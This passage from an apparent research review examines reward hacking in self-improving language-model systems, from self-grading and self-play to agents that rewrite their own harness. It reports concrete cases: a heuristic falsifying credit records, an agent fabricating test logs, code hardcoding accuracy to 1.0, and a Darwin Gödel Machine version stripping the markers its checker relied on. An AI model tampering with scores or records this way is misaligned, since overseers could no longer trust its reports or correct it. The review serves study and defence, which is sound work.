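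*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. An update moves a model's parameters in some direction, which one can picture as an arrow. For a given question, voting and true answers produce the same arrow when the majority is right and different arrows when it is wrong. The combined effect of these differences depends on whether they point the same way from one question to the next. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 10, compared with 100 if they all point the same way. If the differences are unrelated, they mostly cancel in a large batch, while whatever the correct signals have in common builds up.

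They measured this on five models by computing the vote update and the true-answer update from the same attempts. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For the main model, the average cosine between true-answer updates for different questions was about 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. A cosine of 0.022 is enough for the shared signal to dominate once a batch has more than about 50 questions. After a correction for sampling noise, the expected vote update pointed the same way as the true-answer update in all five models, within the margin of error.

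At practical batch sizes, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own contribution to the update. In the main model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them. He and colleagues' theorem assumes that every update increases the winning answer's share. These results cast doubt on that assumption, at least for a question in a large and varied batch.

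The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 percent of the true labels at random, the expected direction of the update stayed the same. When they chose which labels to flip by response length, the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the true one fell to 0.29 with about 20 percent flipped, and was slightly negative at about 30 percent. This helps explain why confidence rewards tend to do worse than votes, since confidence rewards favour the same kind of response on every question and their errors add up.

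These results cover early training. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model and followed it for about 20 steps, while the collapses in the other studies often came after hundreds. True answers also improved the model more than voting did in the end. On a standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with voting and to 84.5 percent with true answers. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors tended slightly but measurably in the same direction.

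Both findings can be right. When a model starts to answer 0 to everything, it makes the same mistake on every question, so a larger batch can't cancel the error. Batch size may also have contributed to the collapse on DAPO, where each update used only 16 problems, although the threshold of about 50 comes from a different model.

The two teams reached different conclusions about using fixed labels to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model gave stable training and similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that training on true answers would have given. The teams used different models and measured different things, so developers can't yet assume that fixed labels prevent collapse without drawbacks.

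### When the model's grade is the reward

A model rewarded by voting can get a high reward only if its attempts at least agree. Africa and Ting (2026) tested a more direct arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where the model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward.

They first state a condition under which controlling the grade is better than doing the task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some action yields an expected reward of exactly 1 in every state and is always available. Suppose also that actions which can affect the reward only by doing the task have an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that always takes the first action earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that spends one step on the task and then does as well as possible earns at most

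`r + γ / (1 − γ)`

The difference is at least 1 − r. If honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each step of it, whatever the discount factor. A self-grading model meets the condition as long as its honest grades would be below 1, because it can give any answer a 1.

The proof shows that an optimal model gives itself the maximum score, but it doesn't show that the model's answers get worse. A model could solve a problem and then give itself a score of 1, but the reward gives it no incentive to solve the problem first.

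Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was ROUGE, a measure of how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. In one version of the training, the reward was the outside score and the models did not grade themselves. In another, the models graded their own work, but the reward was still the outside score. In the last version, the models' own grades were used as the reward.

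When Llama was rewarded according to the grades it gave its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score, the outside measure of quality, stayed at about 0.05. When the ROUGE score was the reward instead, that score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation fell to around zero or below when the grade no longer set the reward.

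The 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so a grade of 0.7 for a summary that scores 0.2 isn't necessarily inflated. The increase from 0.55 to 0.92 is better evidence, since both figures use the same scale and the model graded itself in both cases.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive, but the explanation may be simpler. If a model always gives itself a 1, its inflation is 1 minus its accuracy, so a model that classifies 80 percent of the reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

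Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting take this to mean that capable models may treat honest work and grade inflation as two sources of reward, but in this version only the grade brought reward. Mistral more likely kept getting arithmetic right because nothing in the training discouraged correct answers.

Keeping the grade out of the reward removed the immediate incentive to inflate it in these two small models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. If developers use its grades to decide whether to release it or what to train it on next, it could inflate them to influence those decisions.

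Self-assessment works better when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues trained models on the number-combining game that *Countdown-Code* also uses, and had each model judge whether its own expressions were correct. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. The true score kept rising, and an instruction-trained model improved from just above 60 percent to over 80 percent. A model can easily confirm that 3 × 7 + 5 is 26, but it has no such calculation for checking the quality of a summary.

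### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

In self-play training, a proposer invents problems and a solver tries to solve them. Often the same model plays both roles. The solver learns little from a problem that it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same reward. The proposer therefore needs a reward that favors problems the solver solves only some of the time.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that practises on tasks built from Python programs, uses a simple formula for this. As *CompassPlay* (2026) describes it, if the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

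`1 − s, provided that 0 < s < 1`

A task that the solver always or never solves earns none of this reward. Among the rest, harder tasks earn more.

The formula doesn't distinguish hard problems from faulty ones. Suppose a problem has a wrong official answer, and one of the solver's eight attempts matches it. The proposer receives a reward of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, whereas a sound and useful problem that the solver gets right half the time earns only 0.5. This also harms the solver's training, because its only reward is for matching a wrong answer.

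If each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of matching, all eight will fail to match about 34 percent of the time, and the proposer will get no reward. Its average reward is then about 0.53, still slightly more than the 0.50 for the useful problem. If the chance of a match is only 1 in 100, the average falls to about 0.07. The exploit therefore works best with answers that are easy to guess, such as small whole numbers or multiple-choice letters.

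Absolute Zero blocks this route by running the programs, so the official answer is whatever Python computes. But a correct answer doesn't make a task worth learning from. A program could scramble its input through hundreds of steps and print a number from 1 to 8. If the solver can't follow the steps, it has to guess, and the proposer gets the same rewards as before. The system would keep returning to such tasks, much as an agent that seeks surprise keeps watching a noisy television.

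Other systems give the highest reward to problems that the solver gets right half the time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, use

`1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|`

This formula gives the useful problem a score of 1 and the faulty one only 0.25. But an ill-posed yes-or-no question can also score 1 if the proposer marks "yes" as correct and the solver answers "yes" half the time.

When a system both sets its own tasks and marks its own work, each can worsen the problems of the other. R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains its solver on the majority vote among the solver's own answers and rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50 percent, according to He and colleagues. A problem on which a wrong answer gets half the votes and the right one gets 30 percent therefore earns the proposer close to the full reward, and training on the vote then teaches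 the solver the wrong answer.

### Quality gates

Huang and colleagues report that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty often creates tasks that seem difficult because they are ill-posed or unsolvable. To prevent this, they add a quality gate that withholds the difficulty reward from any task that fails a set of checks. The checks draw on a library of "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and checking programs for particular kinds of task.

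For tasks that require a model to call software tools, a problem proposed with one of these skills must have the right format and pass the skill's own checking program. The solver then attempts the problem ten times, and its most common answer must match the proposer's. A faulty problem would normally fail this last check if the solver reached the proposer's answer only once in ten attempts.

But the check relies on the solver's votes, so it would also reject a sound problem if the solver's most common answer were wrong, even though the solver has most to learn from such problems. And it would accept a faulty problem if the proposer and solver made the same mistake, which is a real risk because both start as copies of one model. For logic puzzles, Huang and colleagues instead use a deterministic checking program, which doesn't have this weakness.

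The full system raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average tool-use score from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for self-play without skills. It raised another model's score from 20.7 to 63.6, while self-play without skills reached only 20.8 because the model couldn't invent valid tasks without help. These comparisons don't show how much the gate contributed, since the version without skills also filtered out bad tasks. They suggest that guidance on how to write a task can matter more than removing bad tasks afterwards.

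### Rewards for progress on outside problems

A gate can show that a task is sound, but not that the solver will learn anything useful from it. Some newer methods reward the proposer when its tasks help the solver with problems from outside the loop.

The most direct way to judge proposed tasks is to train a solver on them and measure whether it improves. SOAR, a 2026 method, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for any gain in accuracy. This requires reference problems with known answers and a great deal of computation. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours because each step required 16 smaller training runs.

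*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without running the extra training. It calculates the direction in which the solver's parameters would move if the solver trained on a proposed task with a verified solution, and the direction if it trained on solutions to the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. If they point the same way, a small step of training on the task should also improve the solver on the reference problems. A scrambled program whose output the solver can only guess would probably score poorly, because learning that output should do little for other problems.

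For coding, the outside information was just 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table gives the average accuracy of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards for the proposer.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver learns) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Alignment with the 32 problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

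On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the proposer no reward, although the no-reward baseline comes from a single run. The gain from alignment is clearer for coding than for mathematics, where the three alignment runs varied by about as much as the average improvement.

In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer exploited this reward too. *CompassPlay* had no outside solutions here, so it gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the direction of a proof is to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the given theorem, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the rate had fallen below 1 percent by iteration 40. Multiplying the alignment reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the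 copying. The coding experiment didn't need this protection, because the proposer hadn't seen the 32 problems and so couldn't copy them.

These repairs are hardest to apply where no program can check an answer. Yu and colleagues found that existing research on self-play is concentrated in areas such as code and mathematics. For creative writing, a system usually has to rely on another model to judge its work. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. On average, each model chose the better response only 36 to 54 percent of the time. Written criteria raised this to 64 to 84 percent. Even with these criteria, the best judge was wrong in about one case in six, and a system trained on its judgements would tend to produce more of the responses it wrongly prefers.

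## Systems that rewrite their own code

Self-play training changes a model's parameters but not the program that runs the training. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, could change much of its own program. It explored mathematics, circuit design and war games by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalize any operation that has often succeeded. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so it could use heuristics to examine, alter and create other heuristics. Each had a "Worth" from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and EURISKO tended to choose those with a higher Worth.

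*Nature of Heuristics III* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, which quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. Careful monitoring showed that whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers, so it gained credit for other heuristics' work.

This was reward tampering, since H59 falsified the records that determined its Worth. Lenat found it particularly hard to prevent because heuristics could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

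Some bad rewrites did not raise a score. In one experiment, EURISKO wrote a heuristic that recommended deleting every machine-written heuristic. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which solved the problem.

EURISKO also designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely by finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of 10, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so this wasn't reward hacking, but it would have been if he had wanted designs for real warships. Lenat claimed about 60 percent of the credit for the win. He checked the program's work after about every 12 hours of running and deleted heuristics that looked wrong, whereas newer systems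 can run for days without that kind of supervision.

### The loop and where it can go wrong

Newer self-rewriting agents usually keep the same language model and change only their harness, the code that runs the model's search, memory, tools and checks.

One round of the loop starts from a saved version of the agent. A language model reads that version's code and the records of its performance, then proposes a change and makes it. The loop runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, scores the results, records the score, and keeps or discards the new version. The next round starts from one of the kept versions.

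*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) divides this process into five functions. An edit to any of them could raise the score without making the agent better at its tasks.

| Function | What should happen | An edit that could raise the score anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The changed agent works on the tasks | Read a file that contains the answers |
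| Evaluation | A program turns the results into a score | Leave some failed tasks out of the average |
| Recording | The loop saves the score with the new version | Replace the real accuracy with 1.0 |
| Selection | The loop keeps or discards the version | Compare only the best of several noisy scores |
| Propagation | Later versions receive the code, records and memory | Save answers to the test tasks for later use |

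The example of the false accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues. In an otherwise mostly harmless change, two lines of code set the accuracy to 1.0 just before the program saved it.

Later versions inherit such a flaw because each edit changes only part of the code. Selection can then preserve the flaw. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and an edit leaves 20 of its failures out of the average. Its score rises from 50 percent to 62.5 percent, and the loop keeps the edit. A later version might solve 55 tasks and also restore the missing failures. Its accurate score of 55 percent is lower than 62.5 percent, so a loop that keeps only higher scores will discard it. A version that solves 55 tasks but keeps the flaw would score about 69 percent, and the loop would keep it.

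If a system edits its own code to always record a score of 1.0, every descendant also scores 1.0, so the loop can no longer use scores to distinguish improvements from mistakes.

How much an agent can hack its reward depends on what it can edit. If the scoring program and the selection rule are outside the agent's code, the agent can't rewrite them directly, but it may still control the information they use.

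### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relied on are impractical for a modern AI system, so the agent tests each change on programming problems instead.

The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It picks parents for new versions roughly in proportion to their scores and favours those with fewer offspring, so a low-scoring version can still have descendants. The agent can't edit the archive or the rule for picking parents.

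Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Much of this improvement was probably real, because the best agent from that run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used to select it, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

The reward hacking occurred in a separate run meant to fix a fault in the agent. When the agent's history became very long, its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without using the tool. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes how the agent once made up a log of passing tests. The log became part of its history, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code had passed.

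Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these false reports. The harness added special markers to its records whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's ordinary text for the markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call. An agent's score was its average over three programming tasks, each worth up to 2 points. It could get more than 1 point on a task only if the check found no false reports and the agent used tools in every call to the model.

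In 150 rounds, two versions stood out. Version 96 scored 1.67 by honest means. Earlier versions in its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tool calls that never took place. Version 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been instructed to leave the markers in the records alone but removed them, so the checking program no longer detected false reports even though the underlying fault remained.

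The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and version 114 didn't alter it. But protecting the program wasn't enough, because it relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code.

The edit may have been ordinary programming rather than a deliberate attempt to cheat, since its comments describe a change from text markers to a "structured format". But Zhang and colleagues found that the agent hacked more often when it could see the checking functions, which suggests that some agents fitted their edits to the check. In either case, selection by score alone would favor version 114 as a parent.

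The researchers caught the hack because the archive let them trace every change. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop like this could amplify misaligned behaviour over many generations if its benchmark omits something that matters. They mention the idea of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, much like Lenat's protected meta-level. Such a part would also need information the agent couldn't falsify.

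### An audit of recorded runs

The researchers found the hack in version 114 while closely examining one run. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit the full published records of five systems for similar problems.

The classification records which of the five functions an edit affected and which of seven obligations it broke. Three of the obligations are that a record must match the result it represents, a result must be labeled with the version that produced it, and an evaluation must include every required test. The other four cover valid measurement, correct procedure, limits on access, and protection of files that should not change.

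To test possible auditors, Wang and colleagues had a model plant pairs of edits in real code changes. The two edits in each pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. They chose GPT 5.6 Luna for the audit, mainly because it was cheap. It found 74.9 percent of the edits that broke an obligation and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones.

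| System | What changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | The agent and the routine that proposes changes | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's harness | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Files and settings for research tasks | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
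| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case, because it does automated research but doesn't rewrite its own harness.

The auditor's error rates make these figures hard to interpret. Its 6.3 percent false-alarm rate is for a single edit, and an iteration can contain many. If the auditor had an independent 6.3 percent chance of flagging each of ten harmless edits in an iteration, it would report at least one problem about 48 percent of the time. The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues made the harmless test edits resemble tampering, and most ordinary edits don't. But the auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of its findings by hand too, but the measured error rates come only from planted edits.

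Differences between the systems may be partly due to the size of the changes they make. Larger changes in each iteration give the auditor more chances to find a real problem or raise a false alarm.

The definition also covers much more than reward hacking, because it doesn't require the model to have intended anything or the edit to have raised a score. Problems with provenance, the record of where a result came from, made up 48 percent of AFlow's findings. An agent that mislabels its results has a real fault but may have gained nothing from it. So the 84.6 percent figure for ADAS doesn't mean that ADAS cheated in that share of its iterations, and the audit doesn't estimate how much of any system's improvement was false.

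Leaving out intent makes sense because a loop will keep an accidental edit that inflates the score as readily as a deliberate one. It also means the audit can flag an edit that was meant to improve coding but damaged the records. This helps explain how it flagged 63.1 percent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, even though the system's creators had reviewed the changes and found them focused on better coding. Recording accounted for the largest share of the findings for that system, about 30 percent, although the auditor was much worse at classifying tampering than at finding it. It identified the right function for only 40.2 percent of the planted tampering, with missed cases counted as wrong.

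More worryingly, the systems did not reliably remove problems that arose in earlier versions. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some problems that appeared in the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100. AFlow's runs lasted no more than 20 iterations, and some of its final agents had no detected problems. Wang and colleagues don't establish whether the old problems survived because they raised scores or because no later edit happened to remove them.

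### AIDE² and the parts its agent could not edit

A self-rewriting loop can also produce an agent that hacks less. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for improving an agent that does AI research. The agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, by repeatedly editing it and checking a public score. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which AIDE² scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

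An outer loop proposes a rewrite of the agent, grades the new version, and keeps it only if its grade beats the best so far. The rewrites could change how the agent searched, what it remembered and how it chose a solution to submit. Three other parts were fixed:

- **The held-out score.** The agent could see only the public score, so it couldn't tune its solutions directly to the data behind its grade.
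- **The budget.** Every version had the same amount to spend on each task, so a rewrite couldn't raise its grade by buying more computation.
- **The selection rule.** The highest grade always won, and no rewrite could change how the outer loop made that comparison.

In the main run, a separate agent built by Weco's engineers, AIDE-human, proposed all the changes, rather than the agent being improved. AIDE-human could see each version's grade but stayed the same throughout. In a later test, a partly improved version proposed the changes instead, and its three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for AIDE-human. Srikanth and colleagues consider that comparison inconclusive.

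Over eight days, the main run produced 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites. Because the loop picked the highest of many noisy grades, some of the increase could be luck, so results on tasks outside the loop are better evidence of real improvement.

| Measure | Original agent | Final agent | AIDE-human |
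|---|---|---|---|
| Grade used for selection | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking on graphics-chip programs | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The final agent beat the original on all four outside benchmarks, so its higher grade reflected a real gain in ability. Its lead over AIDE-human on FML-Bench is too small to be meaningful.

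Using the held-out score also changed which rewrites the loop kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have accepted them. Some may have scored poorly on the held-out data by chance, but others probably raised the public score without improving the solutions the agent submitted.

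The agent wasn't completely separated from its grade. On one task, the private scoring script had a bug that made every test case fail if any one failed. The final agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the patch does seem to have made the score more accurate. But an edit to the agent could affect how at least one held-out evaluation ran, and a different patch might have made the score less accurate.

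The fall in reward hacking is the most surprising result, because the loop never selected for it. The test used graphics-chip programs from KernelBench, as the earlier experiments did, but AIDE² hadn't used such tasks for selection. Srikanth and colleagues counted a program as reward hacking if it seemed more than 2 percent faster when run by itself, but then crashed or lost over half of that speed-up when used to train a whole model.

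The rate was 55 percent for the original agent (21 of 38 combinations of program and model), 39 percent for the best version after 47 steps (15) and 32 percent for the final one (12). The drop of nine cases from the first agent to the last is fairly large for a test of this size, but the difference of three between the final agent and AIDE-human could easily be chance. The measure also counts honest failures, so part of the drop may have occurred because the agent got better at engineering, not because it exploited the test less.

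Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the change. One possible cause is that whenever the final agent asks the model for code, it tells the model that private data will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. If this is the cause, the improvement may depend on the model believing that someone will check, as a reward-seeking model's good behaviour would. Another rewrite penalized solutions whose scores were unusually far from the median of the best scores, to avoid lucky results. That rule is an unlikely cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

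The study also can't show that the fixed parts caused the fall. All the agents in the hacking test except AIDE-human came from one run, and every run had the same protections. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the loop several times with selection based on the public score, changing nothing else, and compare how often the resulting agents hack.

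## Whether hacking can be prevented without losing capability

AIDE² kept its agent's score, budget and selection rule out of the agent's reach, and the agent still became more capable. One success doesn't show that protection is free in general, though, and there is a simple argument that it can't be:

1. A system learns from reward only if its behaviour depends on the reward it gets.
2. A self-directed learner does better the more accurately it predicts which actions, tasks and edits will score well.
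3. Accurate predictions of the score also cover actions that raise it without doing the task.
4. To close off those actions, designers need a faultless reward, a limit on what the learner can reach, or a limit on how hard it optimizes.
5. A faultless reward is unattainable, and either kind of limit costs capability.

If all five are true, designers can prevent hacking only by giving up some capability. But each step has a weak point.

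Learning doesn't always need a reward. Language models get much of their ability from predicting text, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists imitation among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. Imitation is of limited use to a learner meant to improve by itself, because imitation alone provides no way to identify when the learner has found something better than its examples.

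If a score measures success accurately enough, predicting what will score well is the same as predicting what will work. The agent in AIDE² couldn't see the private data used to grade it, so the best way to predict its grade was to predict whether a solution would work on new data. A learner can also improve by forming habits for each task without considering its score, although varied training may select against this.

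A learner has to find a loophole before it can exploit it, and how often this happens depends heavily on the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning with an exploitable checker and a secure one for comparison. The gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and the researchers couldn't produce a high rate of hacking in any run within their budget. Many of the apparent hacks were faulty programs that the weaker checker accepted. By contrast, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports hacking in every unprotected run on hard programming problems and in 60 percent of runs on an easier set.

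The list of three ways to close a loophole is also incomplete. Designers can instead leave the loophole open and set up the learning so that the agent gains nothing by using it, as in an uninfluenceable learning process. However, a theorem supports the demand for a faultless reward.

### When a reward is safe to maximize

Skalse and colleagues asked how close an imperfect reward has to be to the intended one before raising it can never do harm. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals, this means that there are policies π and π′ such that

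`J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)`

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a learner that raises one total never lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each row of the table lists the rewards for cleaning the three rooms, in that order.

| Intended reward | Observed reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher |
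| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen but are worth less |

These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the pair in the top row becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic has an observed and intended reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, averages 0.9 observed and 1.9 intended, so it ranks lower on observed reward even though it is the better robot.

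The theorem generalizes this to any set of available policies that includes at least one policy and every small change to its action probabilities. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

The reason is easiest to see for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst. Suppose both reward functions agree on which policies are best and worst. Another policy might be as good as a 60 percent chance of the best policy under the intended reward, but only as good as a 40 percent chance under the observed reward. Tossing a coin with a 50 percent chance of the best policy is then worse than this other policy under the intended reward but better under the observed one, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. To rule this out, the two percentages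 must match for every policy, which means the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

Considering only near-optimal policies, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because both sets still include all the small variations around some policy. The main exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of them behave differently, an unhackable reward always exists that isn't equivalent to the intended one and doesn't score every policy the same. Some infinite sets also allow this, if they leave out enough of the small variations.

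A computer can store only finitely many different networks, so technically every real system falls under the exception. This helps little in practice, because the unhackable reward might differ from the intended one only by treating two policies as equally good, and a designer who could write such a reward could nearly write the intended one.

The theorem addresses whether hacking is possible, not how likely it is. Its definition of hackable counts any disagreement between the two rewards, including cases where a policy is excellent but scores badly. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a dishwashing reward that ignores climate change may do no harm. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore supports the claim that only a faultless reward is safe under unlimited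 optimization, but experiments are needed to determine whether practical protections reduce capability.

### Freezing the reward

The simplest way to limit what a learner can change is to freeze its reward function, so that it can choose its tasks or rewrite its methods but can't change how they are scored. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes using a version of the model from before reinforcement learning to grade the open-ended parts of office-style tasks, such as analysing documents and updating databases. The model in training couldn't change how this earlier version graded.

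Freezing the reward function prevents a learner from tampering with it, but the learner can still exploit its flaws. Freezing also rules out the gains that limited agents can get from a better internal reward. Neither Xiaomi nor Weco AI reports a run in which the learner could edit its reward, so their results don't show how large those gains would be. In the small simulated tasks of Opryshko and colleagues, a frozen reward model worked well except where it contained errors. Freezing may therefore sacrifice little capability when the reward is right, but it prevents the learner from correcting a reward that is wrong.

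### Rating one action and taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the gain from tampering without blocking the act. Their agent learns from a supervisor's approval, a rating that accounts for an action's later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other. It learns only about the rated action.

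Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. It does each half the time. An ordinary learner gets a rating of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. In the decoupled version, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes. It tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

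Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. It can fail if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering itself. In the example, tampering would then average 5 and working only 1. But if the agent tampered in 5 percent of steps, tampering would average 0.5, which is less than working. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method works in such cases if tampering is rare enough.

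They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Two blocks store each piece of feedback as the distance between them, and the agent can push the blocks. These are the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for the versions of the method that adjust the policy directly:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
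| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had no incentive to tamper, so its 6 percent tampering rate is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate but reduced the return by about 7 percent.

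This small loss in capability depends on accurate approval. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and a designer who had such a network would have little need to train another agent. The experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to get good ratings from people, who would also have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

The tampering detector shows how later methods might fail. It stopped 98 percent of episodes when tested on an ordinary agent it hadn't encountered before, but an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

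### Rewarding only the next step

Most of the fall in tampering came before decoupling, when the agent switched to learning from approval and looked only one step ahead. *MONA* applies the same idea to language models. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only if its overseer approves of each step. It gets no extra reward if a step later helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

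In one experiment, language models wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement, and this instruction may have affected what they learned.

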